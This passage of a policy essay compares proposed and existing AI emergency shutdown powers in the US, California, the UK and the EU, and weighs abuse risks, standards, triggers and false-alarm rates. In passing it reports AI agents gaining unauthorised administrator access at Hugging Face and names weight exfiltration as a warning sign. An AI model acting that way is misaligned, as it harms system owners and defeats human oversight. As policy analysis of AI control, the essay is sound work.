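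The SAFE AI Act, published as an outline on November 19, also includes emergency powers, but how well they would work depends on definitions its sponsors still have to write. Small differences in wording can matter a lot, as with "has occurred" and "is likely to occur" in the House bill.

California officials would step in only when a company refused to contain its system, according to CalMatters. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, UA.News reported. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to lift the order once the immediate danger passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance. The House bill includes neither step.

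California Governor Gavin Newsom also wants the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The state could use that power before an emergency, while a shutdown order responds to one. Both powers need legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so any bill would probably go to his elected successor, Xavier Becerra.

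In Britain, a member of Parliament has proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Officials could check that a data centre had shut down more easily than that a model had, but the shutdown would also stop everything else running there and would not affect a model running abroad. The government's export powers under a 2002 law could cover some AI technology, according to Mondaq. But like the American rules, they are mainly meant to stop risky technology from leaving the country, so they are poorly suited to a domestic emergency.

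Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The Act classifies software that sorts emergency patients as high-risk, so staff at a hospital using it would have to be able to stop it. The article doesn't give regulators the right to press the button, and pressing it would stop only that hospital's software.

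Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to fix a breach, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. The only condition the article sets for a restriction or withdrawal is that the measure must be necessary and appropriate. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's promises binding.

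A company that ignores the Commission risks the 3% fine. It can challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but the measure stays in force unless a judge suspends it. This is the strongest power in the table that is already law, but it covers only the EU market and has no emergency timetable. A company could withdraw its model from European customers and keep running it in its own laboratory, which is where the July attack began.

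### Abuse, overbreadth and minimum standards

The Fable 5 episode gives opponents of shutdown powers a good reason to fear political abuse. Zafar recounts that the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply chain risk before the Commerce Department issued the directive. This doesn't prove that the directive was retaliation, but outsiders couldn't rule that out because Commerce never explained itself. Four days before the directive, Heath's (2026) *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* criticised President Trump's new executive order on AI for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts.

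The AI Kill Switch Act would be better than an unexplained letter, since the Secretary would have to identify an incident, report to Congress and defend the order in court. But the two officials the Secretary has to consult serve the same president. The bill also exempts non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information requests, so the public might never see the evidence.

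The larger problem is that the bill leaves export controls unchanged. An official who couldn't identify a covered incident could still send a company a letter like the one in June. The new law would limit abuse only if it also prevented officials from using other laws to stop an AI service inside the United States. Congress could further reduce the risk of abuse by requiring an independent technical body to confirm the facts before the Secretary acts, except in the first few hours of an emergency.

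State powers carry a similar risk. Newsom used his announcement to attack Trump's approach to AI, and CalMatters noted that he is widely expected to run for president. A company that had supported one of his opponents might not trust his officials to be neutral. California's plan to give regulators unredacted findings from licensed auditors would help, because a court could compare an order with those findings.

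Senator Rand Paul objects that a shutdown mandate is too broad. The deleted test in the earlier example supports his objection, as does the Secretary's power to rewrite the definitions of covered companies and models every year. The current thresholds limit the bill to a few very large companies, but a future Secretary could extend it to smaller ones after considering the burden on them. These are arguments for narrowing the definitions and keeping the thresholds in the statute, where only Congress can change them, but not for letting the largest developers operate without an off switch.

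Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, warns that minimum standards can become ceilings. Once the law defines an adequate switch, a company has less reason to build a better one, and its lawyers may advise against promising more than the law requires. This is a real risk when a standard specifies equipment. If the law required three cut-offs, companies would build three and stop considering whether they all depended on one password.

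A standard that measures performance would be less likely to have this effect. It could require companies to publish how long they took to stop their models in a drill, and customers could choose a supplier that took four minutes over one that took 50. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects developers who can shut down their agents to win customers that their competitors can't. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to exceed the minimum. But they had that reason before July, and none appears to have published a drill result, so even a modest minimum would probably improve on current practice.

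### When to act, and when a court should hear the case

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers haven't made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would stop or when it would be justified. The House bill is clear about who decides, but less clear about what would stop, because it doesn't define a shutdown. Its definition of loss of control leaves the question of when a shutdown is justified almost entirely to the Secretary. Two officials could also read the same log and disagree about whether it met California's stricter-sounding standard of "compelling evidence".

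Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly argues that such proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. Legislators could make this easier by listing events that an official can check, such as an agent entering a computer without its owner's permission, copies of a model's weights turning up on machines the developer doesn't control, or the developer failing to confirm a stop within four hours. Any of these would give an official a reason to investigate immediately and a court something definite to review, though none would prove that a catastrophe is coming.

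Under both the House bill and California's plan, a company has to obey before a judge has heard its side. American law has long allowed this in emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that health inspectors could seize and destroy food they believed was spoiled without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards if the food had been good. The same reasoning applies to a model that is attacking hospitals. A court hearing the following week would have been too late to stop OpenAI's agents from gaining administrator access at Hugging Face, which took them less than 13 hours.

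But a lawsuit afterwards would help an AI company less than it would the owner of the food, because the bill provides no compensation for a mistaken order. If the Secretary took the full five days to consider a petition filed at the 48-hour limit, a company earning $178 million a day could lose up to $1.2 billion in revenue before it got an answer. The company could instead go straight to the appeals court, which could suspend the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

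A time limit would protect companies without delaying the first response. Federal courts can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. A shutdown order could lapse after seven days unless a judge agreed that the danger continued. To keep the order in force, the government would have to produce its evidence within that week. With Fable 5, it did not produce its evidence in 19 days.

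The opposite danger is that officials wait for certainty and act too late. A lower standard of evidence would let them act sooner, but it would also produce many more false alarms, because real precursors of a catastrophe are presumably rare. Suppose the government receives 1,000 alarming reports a year and ten of them are the start of something catastrophic. An official who correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags only 5% of the others would issue

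10 × 0.90 = 9 justified orders and 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50 unjustified ones

Only about 15% of the orders would be justified, even though the official's judgment was good. If each order shut down a leading model, companies and their customers would soon demand the law's repeal. An official who feared that reaction might start ignoring reports, including the nine that mattered.

The law should therefore require less evidence for milder measures. Cutting off an agent's web access for a day does limited damage if the alarm is false, and a company can restore access in minutes. Officials could order this kind of cutoff on a single credible report. They would need stronger evidence to shut down a whole model, and a judge's approval to keep it off for more than a week.
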